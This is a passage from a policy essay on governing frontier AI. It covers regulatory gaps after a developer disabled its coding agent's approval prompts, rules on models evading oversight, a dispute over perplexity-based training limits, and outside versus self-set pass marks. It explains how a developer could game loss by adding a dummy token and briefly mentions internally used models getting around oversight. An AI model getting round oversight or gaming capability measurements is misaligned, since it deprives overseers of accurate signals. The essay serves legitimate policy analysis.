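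In June, without waiting for Congress, the executive branch ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 a few days after launch, citing national security. Anthropic disputed the danger and said the government had shown it almost none of the evidence. Hadfield used the case to argue that nobody has a neutral way to settle such disputes. If the government can block a model without publishing the standard for approval, the public has to trust the government much as it would have to trust a developer. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has since given developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

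### Loosening oversight without releasing anything

Most of these rules apply when a developer releases a model or has an incident. Anthropic did neither when it turned off Claude Code's approval prompts by default. SB 53 requires a report when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, and changing a setting in an app doesn't obviously count. The law also requires large developers to explain how they manage the risk that a model they use internally will get around oversight, but this doesn't cover a developer's own decision to supervise its models less.

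The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee and stop them, and to assess a system again if they change it substantially. Removing an approval step might well count as a substantial change. But the provider would usually carry out the new assessment itself, and the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include writing ordinary software with an agent.

Of the three federal bills, Hashim and colleagues describe only the SAFE AI Act as dealing directly with oversight. It would let the government require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". They read this mainly as a power to stop companies from fully automating AI research. It is less clear whether the power would apply to the default settings of a product that customers use.

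In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic voluntarily publishes figures on how well it can oversee its agents and intervene in what they do on its own systems. As a modest first step, a regulator could require similar figures for customers' agents, before and after a developer changes how often those agents ask for approval.

### A dispute over the pass mark

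In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a shared measure of AI capability that developers could use to set limits on themselves. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It applies to pretraining, the first stage of a model's training. The model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the *i*th correct token out of *N*, then

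loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*, and perplexity = *e*^loss

The sum runs over all *N* tokens. A model that gives every correct token a 50 per cent chance has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower figures are better.

Under OpenAI's proposal for common limits on training, developers would commit not to cross a limit "based on perplexity and other measurements" until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Sam Altman backed the idea of common limits. Pachocki expects new and transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's test data.

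Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and behave as an assistant, so it misses much of what makes models capable. It is also easy to game, and limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

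OpenAI and Anthropic both had something to gain from how a limit on a model's loss was measured. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple limit per token would have stopped Anthropic sooner. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one splits the passage into 1,300 tokens, its loss per token is 0.77. If the other splits it into 1,600, its loss per token is 0.63, so only the second appears to have fallen below a limit of 0.7. OpenAI employees replied that they had made no specific proposal and that the difference was easy to adjust for. In this example, dividing by the number of words instead of tokens would remove the difference.

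Kaplan's objection could be right despite Anthropic's stake, and outsiders can test part of it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Two models could be a special case. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, examined 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, after adjusting for how they split text. Among models with the same loss, scores on a capability index still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a limit on loss could at most halve the pace of progress.

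That supports Kaplan's first objection, but it also means loss tracks much of progress. Ivanov warns that the result may not hold for closed models, especially if a limit led companies to put all their effort into the later stages of training.

A developer could game the loss by altering its model to put half the probability in each prediction on a meaningless token that never appears in real text. The probability of every correct token would halve, which adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the loss. A model with a loss of 0.70 would then measure 1.39, although anyone could restore its full ability by ignoring the extra token. An inspector would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one. Davidmanheim still thinks loss is harder to game than most alternatives.

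Another useful check is whether people outside the company raise the same problem. Four days before Kaplan replied, Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) called the measure useful but listed the missing later training and the difficulty of comparing companies as obvious flaws. Kaplan's first objection could therefore occur to someone who isn't a rival of OpenAI.

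When nobody outside can test an objection, the best evidence of the objector's motives is what they would accept instead. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, which is a good sign. A better sign would be if Anthropic named a combination of measures and a level that could stop its own next model. If Anthropic found a new flaw in every repaired version of OpenAI's proposed measure, self-interest would become the more likely explanation. The same test applies to OpenAI, which knew its own scores when it proposed the measure. Companies could make their motives matter less by agreeing on a limit before any of them knew how its next model would score.

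### The case against outside control

Outsiders may not have enough skilled people to do these tasks well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a government check on new models is only as strong as the agency that runs it, which in the United States would be the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But it adds that government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry, because there are only about five leading developers. Hadfield prefers private verifiers because the necessary tests don't exist yet, and she thinks a market would attract more talent to building them.

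Cotra worries that people are talking about verification before the science is ready for it. She wants companies and outside investigators to first publish much more of the evidence behind their conclusions, so that other scientists can judge both groups. Those scientists could be harmed by a catastrophe but would gain much less from moving fast than a developer's employees would, so they would probably weigh safety against speed differently when helping to set a pass mark.

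Delay is a more serious problem for AI than for aircraft. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into force, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models had been falling by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, seven times faster than before. At that rate, the loss would fall through Pachocki's whole window, from 0.7 to 0.68, in about seven weeks. OpenAI measured the loss on a small set of its own code, so the trend may not last, but a regulator that took a year to review each model could easily be judging one that its developer had already replaced. Checks after release avoid this problem because they don't delay the release.

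Rules can also keep a bad test in use. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, seemed hard in 2020, when the best model scored 43.9 per cent. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-4 had reached 86.4 per cent by 2023, and about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so scores soon stopped being informative. A law that set its threshold at 80 per cent would have treated every leading model since then as equally dangerous. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) similarly criticises laws based on the assumption that progress comes from larger pretraining runs. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Freedman argues that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work".

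This is a good argument against writing a particular score into a statute, but not against letting an outsider choose the score. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends that governments keep the power to update thresholds and replace the measures behind them. A developer that sets its own pass mark can change it even faster than a government can, but it can also lower the mark when its next model is about to fail.

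Developers would still try to influence a pass mark set by an outsider. OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act in September, and Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged that draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are now. A law could limit this influence by requiring the regulator to publish its reasons for any change to a pass mark, and by barring changes for models already being tested.
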